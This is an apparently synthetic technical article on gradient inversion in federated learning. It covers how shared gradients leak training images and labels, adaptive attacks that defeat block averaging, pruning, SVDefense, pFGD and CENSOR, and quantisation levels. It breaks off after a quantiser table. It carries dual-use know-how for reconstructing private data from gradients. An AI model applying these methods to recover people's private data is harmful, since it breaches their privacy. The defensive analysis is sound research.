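# Block averaging and quantisation of gradients as a defence against data reconstruction

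## How a shared gradient reveals the data behind it

Block averaging and quantisation coarsen a gradient, the list of numbers that records how a model's error would respond to a small change in each of its parameters. Both are used as low-computation defences in federated learning, in which several parties train one model together by sharing gradients instead of their data. Gradients are often unsafe to share, although engineers long assumed otherwise. Gradient inversion, which rebuilds training inputs from the gradient computed on them, has recovered photographs and sentences nearly intact. Block averaging leaves fewer distinct numbers in the gradient, and quantisation leaves fewer bits per number. Both are meant to keep enough information to train the model but too little to rebuild the data.

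### One round of federated learning

A server holds the shared model, and clients such as phones or hospitals hold the private data. In each round, the server sends the current parameters $W$ to some of the clients. Each of these clients runs its own examples through the model, measures the error with a loss function $L$, computes the gradient $g = \partial L/\partial W$ and sends $g$ back. The server then averages the gradients it receives and subtracts a small multiple of the average from $W$.

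That version is called FedSGD. To save bandwidth, each client in federated averaging (FedAvg) takes several such steps on its own copy of the model before it returns the total change. In one comparison in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), a small network needed 1,468 rounds of FedSGD to reach 97% accuracy on handwritten digits, but only 34 rounds when clients took many local steps. Local steps also blur the contribution of any single example, so the leak is clearest in the plain FedSGD gradient.

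These systems are widely used. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) lists mobile keyboards and voice assistants among their applications, and warns that updates can reveal private data to the service provider unless something hides the individual contributions.

Researchers usually assume that the attacker is the server. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) distinguishes an honest-but-curious server, which can inspect every message but cannot tamper with training, from a malicious server, which can do both. Here, an active server is one that alters the model it sends out so that the returned gradients reveal more. Researchers disagree about how seriously to take this threat. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of gradient inversion, consider the active server an excessive assumption because clients could notice an altered model. Gong, Zhang and colleagues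 (2026), in *ARES*, respond with an attack that keeps the architecture intact and changes only the weights and biases, which clients have to accept from the server anyway.

Even an honest-but-curious server has the model, the gradient, the dimensions of the data and the number of examples. It can also add a prior, meaning general knowledge of what plausible inputs look like.

### The exact leak from a fully connected layer

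For one kind of layer, inversion is a division. In a fully connected layer, neuron $i$ multiplies every input $x_j$ by a weight, adds up the products and adds a bias:

$$z_i = \sum_j W_{ij}x_j + b_i.$$

Write $\delta_i = \partial L/\partial z_i$ for the sensitivity of the loss to that neuron. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects the loss only through $z_i$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i x_j, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = \delta_i.$$

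The client sends both the weight and bias gradients. Dividing the weight gradients of neuron $i$ by its bias gradient cancels $\delta_i$ and returns the input $x$. The attacker needs only one neuron with $\delta_i \neq 0$. This works for any later layers, because they affect these gradients only through $\delta_i$.

A small case, with numbers invented for the purpose, shows the division at work. Take a four-pixel image $x = (0.9, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6)$ and two neurons with weights $(0, 1, 1, 0)$ and $(1, -1, 0, -1)$ and zero biases. Their outputs are 0.5 and 0.2. Let the targets be 1 and 0 and the loss half the sum of squared errors, so that each $\delta_i$ is output minus target: $-0.5$ and $0.2$. The client then sends:

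| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | −0.45 | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.5 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.2 |

Dividing either row by its last entry gives back $(0.9, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6)$. Without the bias column, each row would still show the pixels in the proportions 9:1:4:6, so the attacker would lose only their scale and sign.

Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues proved in *Inverting Gradients* (2020) that this works through a stack of fully connected layers, whatever follows the stack. Most image classifiers begin with convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the picture, and have a fully connected layer only near the end. There the division recovers that layer's input, a set of processed features from which the attacker must still reconstruct the pixels. The last layer's gradient also reveals the label. With the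 standard cross-entropy loss and a single example, the bias gradient for each class is the predicted probability, with one subtracted for the true class, so the only negative entry identifies the label. Many attacks therefore treat labels as known.

With several examples in a batch, a neuron's ratio is generally a weighted mixture of them, unless only one example activates the neuron. The attack in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) recovers the examples that activate a neuron alone, subtracts their contribution from the gradient, and looks for neurons that are now left with only one example. An honest-but-curious server using this attack recovered 99.7% of the images in ImageNet batches of 64 and 94.7% in batches of 128. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it recovered 48% and under 2%, so the recovery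 rate depends heavily on the data. The tests used a freshly initialised two-layer network and 64-bit arithmetic. Precision matters because the attack accepts a candidate image only if the image reproduces the bias gradients that the server received.

### Inversion by optimisation

Where no division is available, the attacker can search. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, start from a trial input $x'$ and a trial label $y'$ made of random noise. They run the trial through the shared model, compute its gradient and measure the squared distance to the gradient $g$ that the client sent:

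$$\min_{x',\,y'} \left\lVert \frac{\partial L(x', y')}{\partial W} - g \right\rVert^2.$$

They then repeatedly adjust the pixels of $x'$ and the entries of $y'$ to shrink that distance, keeping the model's parameters fixed. Each adjustment requires the derivative of a gradient, so the network has to be twice differentiable. Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced its usual activation function with a smooth one.

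In the four-pixel case, with the targets known, a grey trial image with every pixel at 0.5 produces a gradient at a squared distance of 1.58 from the received gradient, while the true image produces one at a distance of zero.

Zhu and colleagues recovered small images almost pixel for pixel. They also recovered sentences from a language model's gradient, with a few wrong word fragments. The conditions were easy for the attack, with random, untrained weights, at most eight images in a batch and a resolution of at most 64 by 64 pixels.

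Geiping and colleagues changed the objective to suit trained networks. Their argument was that the length of a gradient mostly reflects how far training has progressed, while its direction carries the information about the input. So they compared directions only, and added a penalty for implausible images:

$$\min_{x'} \; 1 - \frac{\langle g', g\rangle}{\lVert g'\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert} + \alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x').$$

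Here $g'$ is the gradient of the trial input, and the fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. TV is total variation, which adds up the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels,

$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{i,j}\sqrt{|x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j}|^2 + |x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j}|^2},$$

and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Natural images are mostly smooth, so a small total variation serves as a crude prior that steers the search away from noise. The grey trial image has a cosine term of 1.34 (the scale runs from 0 to 2) and a total variation of zero.

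On a trained ResNet, a common deep image classifier, this attack returned recognisable pictures where the squared-distance attack failed completely. The older attack was still far better on the small untrained network that Zhu and colleagues had used. Geiping and colleagues changed the search algorithm as well as the objective, so the improvement on the ResNet is not due to the cosine alone.

Newer attacks have replaced both of these, but they still build on the two objectives. *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that searches for a smaller version of the image, which reduces the number of unknowns from 49,152 to 3,072, and then sharpens the result with a neural network trained on public photographs. With 16 images per batch and five local epochs (passes over the client's data), this attack produced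 close likenesses, while the attack by Geiping and colleagues produced nothing useful.

### Scoring a rebuilt image

Papers on attacks and defences mostly report three scores. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is the average squared pixel error (MSE) put on a logarithmic scale. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}\ \text{decibels},$$

so an error of 0.01 gives 20 dB and an error of 0.001 gives 30 dB. It takes no account of where the errors fall. Faint grain over a whole portrait can cost as much as a blot that hides the face, and a sharp copy shifted by a few pixels can score worse than a blur.

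SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows $a$ and $b$ taken from the same place in the two images. With means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$, covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ and two small constants that prevent division by zero,

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)},$$

averaged over all windows. Identical images score 1. SSIM registers edges and texture better than PSNR does, but it still penalises an object that turns up in the wrong place. That is a real gap, because Geiping and colleagues found that reconstructions from trained networks often move or duplicate objects.

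LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a trained vision network and measures the distance between their internal features. Identical images score zero. LPIPS tolerates small shifts and matches human impressions of quality more closely than pixel-by-pixel comparison does. However, it does not weight details by how private they are, so a legible name badge may barely change the score because it occupies very little of the photograph.

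None of the three scores measures whether a person could recognise what the picture shows. In *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) asked five annotators per image whether they could recognise it, and used the answers to rank 14 classifiers by how much their gradients leaked. They then compared this ranking with the one each score produced, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for full agreement and around 0 for none. Tau was 0.29 for SSIM and 0.40 for LPIPS.

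The scores also diverge, mostly on bad reconstructions. In *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of data reconstruction attacks, the correlation between SSIM and PSNR was 0.429 over all images and 0.993 once the low-quality ones were left out. Since a working defence produces low-quality images, a fall in PSNR alone is weak evidence of privacy. A mean over a batch would also hide individual successes, such as the several images that Geiping and colleagues could still recognise out of a batch of 100.

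### Coarsening, and tests that ignore it

Before sending its gradient $g$, a client can apply a map $C$ that leaves fewer distinct numbers or fewer bits per number. Block averaging and quantisation are both such maps. The server receives $C(g)$ instead of $g$, and the residual $r = g - C(g)$ is the part that the client withheld.

Suppose an attacker runs the squared-distance search against $C(g)$ as though it were an ordinary gradient. At the true input, the trial gradient equals $g$, so its squared distance from $C(g)$ is $\lVert r\rVert^2$, which is greater than zero. A wrong input may well produce a gradient closer to $C(g)$. The search then moves towards that input, and the poor reconstruction makes the defence appear to work.

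The four-pixel case shows this, again by derivation rather than experiment. The client replaces each neuron's four weight gradients with their mean, −0.25 for neuron 1 and 0.10 for neuron 2, and sends the bias gradients unchanged. The true image's gradient is now at a squared distance of 0.099 from what the server received. The gradient of the flatter image $(0.68, 0.16, 0.34, 0.32)$ is closer, at 0.060, so the search favours that image over the true one. If the attacker averages the trial gradient in the same way before comparing, the distance returns to zero for the true image and becomes 0.018 for the flatter one. Averaging still protects the true image because a whole line of other images now also has zero distance, and the attacker can choose among them only by using a prior. The rest of the apparent protection came from comparing an averaged gradient with an unaveraged one.

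Zhu and colleagues reported that 16-bit gradients did not stop their attack and that 8-bit integers did, but the 8-bit integers reduced accuracy from 76.3% to 53.7%. The attack's objective did not account for the rounding, which weakens this early evidence for low-precision gradients as a defence. Yue and colleagues later obtained recognisable images from 3-bit gradients.

*SVDefense* (Luo, Yau and Song, 2025) provides the cleanest comparison, having tested the same defences twice on handwritten digits. One was pruning, which sets the smallest 90% of gradient entries to zero. Against a standard attack, the rebuilt images had a PSNR of 12.9 dB. When the attacker pruned the trial gradients in the same way, PSNR rose to 36.1 dB and LPIPS fell from 0.50 to 0.02. These figures may not carry over to averaging or rounding, because pruning leaves the surviving entries exact, while the other two alter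 nearly every entry.

The pattern extends beyond image reconstruction. In *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients in Machine Learning*, Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues (2024) trained attackers to infer a sensitive property of a batch of records. Under either pruning or one-bit sign compression, an attacker unaware of the defence did no better than guessing. Neither defence stopped an attacker who knew about it. With pruning, the informed attacker's advantage over guessing was 0.78, compared with 0.94 without any defence.

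Research on adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a classifier, ran into the same problem earlier. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats a test against an unaware attacker as a sanity check and advises against presenting it as a main result. *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* (2024) rates each defence by the best reconstruction that any attack in its test set achieves. That is a better rule, though the rating is only as good as the strongest attack in the set. Yue and colleagues found that federated averaging with no defence looked as private as an ideal defence when judged by the attack of Geiping and colleagues, because that attack was too weak.

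## Replacing blocks of gradient entries with their mean or median

Block averaging divides the gradient into blocks and replaces every entry with the mean of its block. With $d$ entries in blocks of $k$, the client has only $d/k$ distinct numbers to send. How much information about the training input remains in the gradient depends on $k$, but it can depend even more on which entries share a block. No published experiment appears to have tested block means or medians against gradient inversion. The claims below about linear layers and equation counts are therefore derived mathematically, and the experiments described are on closely related methods.

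### The mean is a projection and the median is not

As a matrix, block averaging is

$$P_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1/k & \text{if entries } i \text{ and } j \text{ share a block,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and the client sends $Pg$. Averaging a second time changes nothing, so $P^2 = P$, and the matrix is symmetric. These two properties make $P$ an orthogonal projection: $Pg$ is the closest vector to $g$ among all vectors that are constant within each block. The residual $r = g - Pg$ sums to zero in every block and is perpendicular to $Pg$, which gives

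$$\lVert g\rVert^2 = \lVert Pg\rVert^2 + \lVert r\rVert^2.$$

The client withholds only the differences between entries in the same block. In the four-pixel example, the client sent $-0.25$ for all four weights of neuron 1 and withheld the deviations from that value, $(-0.20, 0.20, 0.05, -0.05)$.

Because $P$ is linear, averaging many clients' block means gives the block means of their average gradient. A fixed $P$ also confines every update to the same $d/k$ directions, which impairs training.

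The median variant replaces each entry with the median of its block. This operation is not linear, since the median of a sum can differ from the sum of the medians. However, multiplying a block by $c$ multiplies its median by $c$. This also holds for negative $c$, provided that the median of a block with an even number of entries is the average of its two middle values.

The median differs from the mean mainly in being less sensitive to outlying entries. A block of $(0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 5.00)$ has a mean of 1.016 and a median of 0.02, so replacing the block with its median removes nearly all of the large entry. If more than half of a block's entries are zero, the median is zero whatever the other entries are. Such blocks are common in networks that use ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero for every negative input, because inactive neurons have zero gradients.

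### How the layout of the blocks decides the leak

For a single input $x$, a fully connected layer has weight gradients $\delta_i x_j$ and bias gradients $\delta_i$. Suppose the client averages the weight gradients in blocks but sends the bias gradients, which are far fewer, unchanged.

Let a block $J$ contain $k$ weights of the same neuron. Its mean is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in J} \delta_i x_j = \delta_i\,\bar{x}_J,$$

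and dividing by $\delta_i$ returns $\bar{x}_J$, the average of those $k$ pixels. The server obtains a lower-resolution copy of the image. For a digit of 28 by 28 pixels in runs of four, the copy has 28 rows of 7 values, or 196 in all. The other neurons return the same 196 values, so a wider layer adds no further detail to this copy.

Now let a block $I$ contain the weights of $k$ different neurons for the same pixel. Its mean is

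$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in I} \delta_i x_j = \bar{\delta}_I\,x_j.$$

The server can compute $\bar{\delta}_I$ from the bias gradients, and the division returns every pixel at full resolution.

For the four-pixel image $(0.9, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6)$, both layouts use blocks of two to reduce eight weight gradients to four numbers. When the blocks average gradients within each neuron, the server recovers only $(0.5, 0.5)$, a flat grey. When they average each pixel's gradients across the neurons, the server receives $(-0.135, -0.015, -0.06, -0.09)$, divides by the mean bias gradient of $-0.15$, and recovers the whole image.

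Blocks across neurons hide the image only if $\bar{\delta}_I$ is zero. This happens at the output of a classifier when the block spans every class. With cross-entropy loss and softmax, which turns the outputs into probabilities $p_i$, $\delta_i$ is $p_i - 1$ for the true class and $p_i$ for every other class (Eloul, Silavong and colleagues, *Mixing Gradients in Neural Networks as a Strategy to Enhance Privacy*). The probabilities sum to one, so the $\delta_i$ sum to zero and the server receives only zeros. The layer's weights are then not updated, as if the client had frozen them. If each block spans only half of the classes, the image can still be recovered. In an untrained ten-class network, for example, every $p_i$ is about 0.1, so $\bar{\delta}_I$ is about $-0.1$ for the half with the true class and about $0.1$ for the other half, and both blocks reveal the image.

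Software usually stores a weight matrix neuron by neuron. Flattening the matrix and cutting it into consecutive blocks therefore produces blocks along neurons, the more protective layout, but only if the block size divides the number of inputs. With 784 input pixels and blocks of five, the first neuron's blocks cover pixels 1–5, 6–10 and so on, with four pixels left over. The next block combines those four with the first pixel of the second neuron, whose own blocks then start at pixel 2.

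After five neurons, the server has the mean of every run of five consecutive pixels. Subtracting neighbouring runs gives $x_j - x_{j+5}$ throughout the image. The blocks that straddle two neurons supply four more equations, for a total of 784 equations in 784 pixels. This system has exactly one solution for almost all values of $\delta$. Blocks of five therefore leak the entire image, while blocks of four leak a 196-value copy.

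Randomly shuffling the pixels into blocks has the same weakness if each neuron gets its own shuffle. Reshuffling every round also gives the server new equations whenever the client reuses an example. A client that wants block averaging to hide something should use the same aligned blocks for every neuron and every round.

### The median on the same layer

Multiplying every value in a block by the same factor multiplies the median by that factor, so blocks along one neuron return $\delta_i$ times the median of the pixels in the block. The server again gets a small copy of the image, made of medians. Thin strokes tend to vanish from it, because when a bright one-pixel line crosses a block of five otherwise black pixels, the median stays black, whereas the mean would be a faint grey. With an odd block size, each value in the copy is the exact brightness of some pixel in the block, although the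 server does not know which one.

Some median implementations return the lower of the two middle values when a block has an even number of entries. A negative $\delta_i$ reverses the order of the entries, so a neuron with a negative $\delta_i$ reveals the upper middle pixel and a neuron with a positive one reveals the lower. Runs of four would then reveal 392 values instead of 196.

Taking the median across neurons gives $x_j$ times the median of the $\delta_i$, so the full image leaks unless that median is zero. At a softmax output, the median is worse for privacy than the mean. In the untrained ten-class network, $\delta$ is $-0.9$ for the true class and $0.1$ for the other nine. The mean over all ten is zero and reveals nothing, but the median is $0.1$ and reveals the image at full resolution. The same is true of any classifier with at least three classes, since only the true class has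 a negative entry. The median shrinks as the model's predictions become more confident, but an attacker can still recover the pixels by dividing by the equally small median of the bias gradients.

### Batches of two

With two inputs, the client sends the average of two such products:

$$g_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\delta_i^{(1)} x_j^{(1)} + \delta_i^{(2)} x_j^{(2)}\right).$$

When a neuron's gradient is a mixture of two images, averaging blocks of its entries produces the same mixture of low-resolution copies of those images. Any method that separates the images in an undefended batch will therefore also separate the low-resolution copies.

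Eloul and colleagues describe one such method for softmax with cross-entropy. Dividing the weight gradients of a class's output neuron by its bias gradient approximately recovers the image with that label, because $\delta$ is close to $-1$ for that image and close to zero for the others. In the untrained ten-class case, the neuron for the first image's class gives $1.125\,x^{(1)} - 0.125\,x^{(2)}$. The approximation improves with the number of classes. On a face dataset with 5,749 classes, they recovered both images with very low error from every random pair they tested. When the two images shared a label, the error was about as large as the images themselves. Block averaging lowers the resolution of the recovered images but does not otherwise change these results.

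Averaging gradient entries across neurons gives one full-resolution mixture of the input images per block of neurons. With a single block whose mean is nonzero, the attacker gets one mixture and needs a prior to separate the images. Two blocks of five classes give the attacker no more information, because the $\delta_i$ sum to zero and the second mixture is therefore the negative of the first. In the untrained network, the server receives $0.05\,(x^{(2)} - x^{(1)})$ if the two labels fall in different blocks, which is a sharp difference image with both outlines visible, and the two images superimposed if the labels fall in the same block. Blocks of two classes give enough independent mixtures to solve for both images when the labels fall in different blocks.

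The median of a mixture is harder to work with because medians do not add. The blocks $(0, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$ both have a median of 0, but their sum $(0, 1, 1)$ has a median of 1. The median may therefore come from a different pixel for each neuron, which leaves the server with no fixed set of linear equations to solve. This gives some protection along neurons, though less where one image dominates the mixture. Taking the median across all ten outputs of the untrained network gives much less. For two images with different labels, eight of the ten entries for each pixel are identical, so the median is proportional to $x^{(1)}_j + x^{(2)}_j$. The server therefore receives both images superimposed at full resolution, whereas the mean would have given it only zeros.

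### Counting equations, and why the count can mislead

In deeper networks the layout no longer gives such clean answers, and a common first estimate is to compare equations with unknowns. Each block mean supplies one equation. A batch of $B$ images with $n$ pixel values each has $Bn$ unknowns, so the equations outnumber the unknowns as long as

$$k < \frac{d}{Bn}.$$

Block averaging with small blocks leaves a large network's gradient with far more numbers than a small image has values. ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million parameters, and an image from CIFAR, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 values. Blocks can therefore reach about 3,800 entries before there are fewer equations than unknown image values. For an ImageNet photograph, which has 150,528 values, the limit is about 78 entries. With eight images in the batch, the limits fall to roughly 480 and 10.

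In the linear layer, ten neurons with 784 weights each, averaged in aligned blocks of four, produce 1,960 means. That is more than twice the number of pixels, but most of the means are redundant, because each neuron gives the same 196 block means of the image, scaled differently. The server can also use the bias gradients to calculate the predicted probabilities and, from those, the differences between the ten outputs. Because it knows the weights, these differences give it at most nine more equations, for a total of at most 205 independent equations for 784 pixels. Blocks of five produce only 1,568 means, but these determine the image. Since 784 is not divisible by five, the blocks fall at different positions in different neurons, so the means are less redundant.

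Independence depends on the rank of $PJ$, where $P$ is the matrix that averages each block and $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each gradient entry with respect to each pixel. To first order, a small change $v$ in the image changes the gradient by $Jv$ and the block means by $PJv$. If $PJ$ has rank $n$, the number of pixels, every small change in the image changes the block means that the client sends. If the rank is lower, some changes in the image leave them the same.

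Extra layers usually raise the rank. In a network with a hidden layer, the gradient of the next layer contains the hidden neurons' outputs, which are different combinations of the same pixels. With blocks of four along each neuron, a hidden layer of $H$ neurons adds at most $H/4$ equations to the original 196. Around 2,500 hidden neurons would be enough to determine all 784 pixels, even though the first layer alone reveals only a blurred image.

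Even if $PJ$ has full rank, the attacker may not recover the image accurately if $PJ$ is badly conditioned, meaning that some image changes barely affect the block means. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of $PJ$, an error of size $e$ in the received numbers can cause an image error of up to $e/\sigma_{\min}$. Projection never increases a singular value. When the blocks are unrelated to the structure of the network and far outnumber the pixels, projection shrinks all the singular values by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{k}$, and the attacker loses almost nothing. Blocks protect more when averaging over them cancels specific directions, as averaging neighbouring pixels cancels fine texture.

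A prior on images reduces the number of unknowns the attacker must recover. On ResNet-18, the smaller search image that Yue and colleagues used would raise the largest permissible block from about 240 entries to 3,800. With a prior, the relevant rank is that of $PJ$ restricted to plausible images. If all the changes to the image that leave the block averages the same produce noise, an attacker who accepts only natural photographs can disregard them.

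The same description applies to other defences. *Optimal Defenses Against Gradient Reconstruction Attacks* (2024) models what the attacker observes as $S(g(x))$, where $S$ is the mechanism the client applies to the gradient. Lower bounds on reconstruction error can start from the same model. Block averaging is the case where $S$ is the deterministic map $P$.

### The nearest published tests

The closest test of averaging comes from federated unlearning, in which a client asks the server to remove the influence of some of its data. *Verifiably Forgotten?* (2025) trains a neural network to rebuild the forgotten images from the difference between gradients before and after removal. One of the defences it tests is gradient smoothing, which blends the gradient with its own moving average over a window of $w$ entries:

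$$g' = (1-\alpha)\,g + \alpha\,\mathrm{MA}_w(g), \qquad \alpha = 0.1.$$

The rebuilt images had a PSNR of 16.8 dB and an LPIPS of 0.39, compared with 17.2 dB and 0.33 in the main undefended test on CIFAR-10. Differences this small mean little, since another defence in the same comparison scored 17.6 dB, above the undefended figure. The result also has limited bearing on block averaging, because an attacker who knows the window can undo a blend with 90% of the original gradient but cannot undo a block mean in the same way. The blend can be undone because it keeps at least 80% of every frequency component (ignoring the ends of the list).

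In a side experiment, *Verifiably Forgotten?* shrank the gradients from 269,722 entries to 134,861 to make them manageable for its own attack. It assigned entries to bins at random and added up each bin, which amounts to block averaging with random blocks of about two entries, apart from a scale factor. The reconstructed images were blurry or distorted. Keeping only 433 principal directions, the ones along which gradients vary most, gave better images.

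This contradicts the equation count, since 134,861 sums are ample for a 3,072-value image and 433 numbers are far too few. The trained network probably needs only a few numbers, if they are the right ones, because it has a strong prior. It probably also has trouble extracting information from random sums. That is a limit of this particular network, and the sums may still contain the information.

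Pruning, another method comparable to block averaging, projects the gradient onto coordinate axes that depend on the gradient itself. *Geminio* (2024) is an attack that magnifies the gradients of chosen examples until they dominate the batch. When clients set 95% of the gradient entries to zero, it still produced images about as good as those it produced with no defence. At 99%, the images were barely perceptible. These pruning rates leave as many numbers as averaging over blocks of 20 and 100, respectively. But pruning keeps the exact values of the surviving entries, so averaging could begin to work at quite different block sizes.

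Clients that use low-rank adaptation send fewer numbers even without a defence, because they train only small add-on matrices and share gradients for those alone. This did not prevent the attack in *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), which reconstructs pictures from the gradients of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, adapted in this way. The reconstructions preserved the content of the pictures under mild noise and under gradient clipping, which caps the gradient's length, and deteriorated only under strong noise.

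### Projections in other bases

Block averaging keeps only the constant component of each block and discards the other $k-1$. A client can instead discard different components. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning with Frequency Transformation* (Palihawadana, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2024) proposes pFGD, which discards some of the gradient's frequency components. SVDefense, by Luo and colleagues, discards the smaller singular values of each layer's gradient matrix. *CENSOR* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with a random direction perpendicular to it.

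Luo and colleagues tested all three on CIFAR-10, though not all against the same attacks:

| Defence | PSNR under gradient matching | PSNR under a trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9 dB | not reported |
| pFGD | 12.9 dB | 17.6 dB |
| SVDefense | 12.5 dB | 14.3 dB |
| CENSOR | 19.3 dB, after the defence switches off | not reported |

In the trained attack, the attacker had data from the same distribution as the client's. The attacker passed this data through a model, applied the defence to the resulting gradients, and trained a network to map the defended gradients back to images.

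In pFGD, the client applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the gradient as a sum of waves, and sets 1% of the coefficients to zero. The server reverses the transform before it averages the updates. Palihawadana and colleagues tested the attack of Zhu and colleagues, and a variant that infers the label first, on 1,000 randomly initialised small networks with one handwritten digit each. They counted a recovered digit as legible if its mean squared error was below about 0.001. The two attacks recovered a legible digit 681 and 747 times without a defence, 36 and 43 times when the client pruned 1% of the gradient without transforming it, and never with pFGD.

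pFGD probably did not remove the image from the gradient. The client dropped 133 coefficients but still sent around 13,000, for a picture with 784 pixels. Every reconstruction had an error of at least 0.9, whereas a black image would score about 0.1 on these digits if pixels run from 0 to 1. The search evidently diverged, so the high errors reflect the search more than the information available to it. The attacker in this test reversed the transform but did not drop the same coefficients from the trial gradient, although the server can see which ones are zero. Under the trained attack of Luo and colleagues, pFGD was the weakest of the five defences compared, and plain Gaussian noise did better, at 15.9 dB.

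It is also not entirely clear which coefficients pFGD drops. Palihawadana and colleagues equate the lowest frequencies with the smallest magnitudes, while Luo and colleagues describe the dropped coefficients only as low-frequency. Luo and colleagues' description would make pFGD nearly the opposite of block averaging, which mostly keeps low frequencies.

**SVDefense.** Any matrix is a sum of simple rank-one matrices, each weighted by a singular value. SVDefense keeps the largest singular values until their squares reach a fraction $T$ of the total. The fraction depends on how evenly the squares are spread, which Luo and colleagues measure by their entropy $e$:

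$$T = 1 - \exp(-\beta e), \qquad \beta = 0.3.$$

An entropy of 3 gives $T = 0.59$. Clients whose data is dominated by a few classes tend to have lower entropy, and the method truncates their gradients more heavily because Luo and colleagues found them easier to invert. Before truncating, the client gives more weight to output channels with large gradients, so that the approximation is most accurate where it matters most for training.

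On CIFAR-10, SVDefense lowered SSIM from 0.84 to 0.14. It also had the best scores of the five defences under the trained attack, which was an adapted attack. Under the strongest-attack rule of *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses*, its PSNR on CIFAR-10 is therefore 14.3 dB, the result of the trained attack. Luo and colleagues consider SVDefense immune to the adaptations that defeated pruning, but they did not report one obvious adapted attack. The client sends the retained singular vectors, so the attacker could project each trial gradient onto them before comparing, and the true image's gradient would then match exactly.

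SVDefense would give no protection to a client with one example if the network begins with a fully connected layer. With a single input, that layer's weight gradient is $\delta x^{\top}$, which has rank one. Truncation always keeps the largest singular value, so it leaves this matrix unchanged, and the division recovers $x$ exactly. The channel weights make no difference because the server reverses them. With two examples, the matrix has rank two, and truncation to rank one leaves a single mixture of the pair. This weakness could not have appeared in the pixels in the ResNet-18 tests, because that network's only fully connected layer is its last.

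Luo and colleagues also prove that truncation raises the upper bound on an attacker's error in estimating the gradient from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + \sqrt{1-T}\,\lVert g\rVert$. This is not a privacy guarantee, which would require a lower bound on the error.

In CENSOR, the client draws a random vector for each layer, subtracts the part along the true gradient, and scales the rest to the gradient's length. It repeats this 20 times and sends the candidate that most reduces its loss. Zhang and colleagues tested CENSOR against five attacks on an untrained ResNet-18, using ten images per dataset. The strongest attack on ImageNet searches through the internal features of a trained image generator, and its reconstruction quality fell from 21.4 dB to 13.3 dB.

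What the server receives says very little about the image. ResNet-18 has 62 groups of parameters, so the lengths and the right angles provide about 124 equations, plus a few bits from the choice among 20 candidates. The difficulty is with learning. If $G$ is the vector that the client sends, $\eta$ the step size and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, then

$$L(W - \eta G) \approx L(W) - \eta\,\langle g, G\rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, G^{\top} H G.$$

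The middle term, which drives ordinary training, is zero by construction, so any improvement has to come from the curvature of the loss. A random direction may well increase the loss.

The published pseudocode has a flaw that can expose the true gradient. It starts with that gradient as the best candidate and replaces it only when a random direction lowers the loss, so the client sends the true gradient if all 20 directions fail. This may be why Zhang and colleagues could still rebuild some recognisable images with one or five candidates but not with ten or twenty.

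In their adapted attack, the attacker generated many perpendicular gradients in the same way as the client and averaged them. This attack was weak and had little reason to work, because averages of random directions tend towards zero. PSNR on ImageNet stayed almost unchanged, at 13.4 dB. Luo and colleagues used a simpler attack. Clients use CENSOR only in the first few epochs, so the attacker can wait until they stop. On handwritten digits, PSNR rose from 8.2 dB during the defended epochs to 16.4 dB afterwards. When Luo and colleagues left the defence on throughout training, final accuracy fell by 8% to 18% on their four tasks.

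## Storing each gradient entry in fewer bits

A quantiser rounds each gradient entry to one of a small set of levels, whereas block averaging merges entries. Engineers designed most quantisers to save bandwidth, and Yue and colleagues argue against treating privacy as a by-product of that saving. How much a quantiser hides depends on the number of levels, the scale that sets their spacing, and whether the client rounds at random.

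### Quantisers from mild to severe

In the four-pixel example, neuron 1 had the weight gradients $(-0.45, -0.05, -0.20, -0.30)$. The table shows what the server would receive under each quantiser. The bit counts exclude the scale, a number the client sends with the rounded entries.

| Quantiser | Bits per entry | Values after decoding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | −0.45, −0.05, −0.20, −0.30 |
| Half precision (float16) | 16 | −0.44995, −0.04999, −0.19995, −0.30005 |
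| Half precision (bfloat16) | 16 | −0.4492, −0.0500, −0.2002, −0.3008 |
| 8-bit integers | 8 | −0.4500, −0.0496, −0.1984, −0.3012 |
| Five even levels | 2.3 | −0.450, 0, −0.225, −0.225 |
| QSGD with $s = 2$ (likeliest result) | 2.3 | −0.579, 0, −0.289, −0.289 |
| Ternary (likeliest result) | 1.6 | −0.45, 0, 0, −0.45 |
| Sign | 1 | −, −, −, − |

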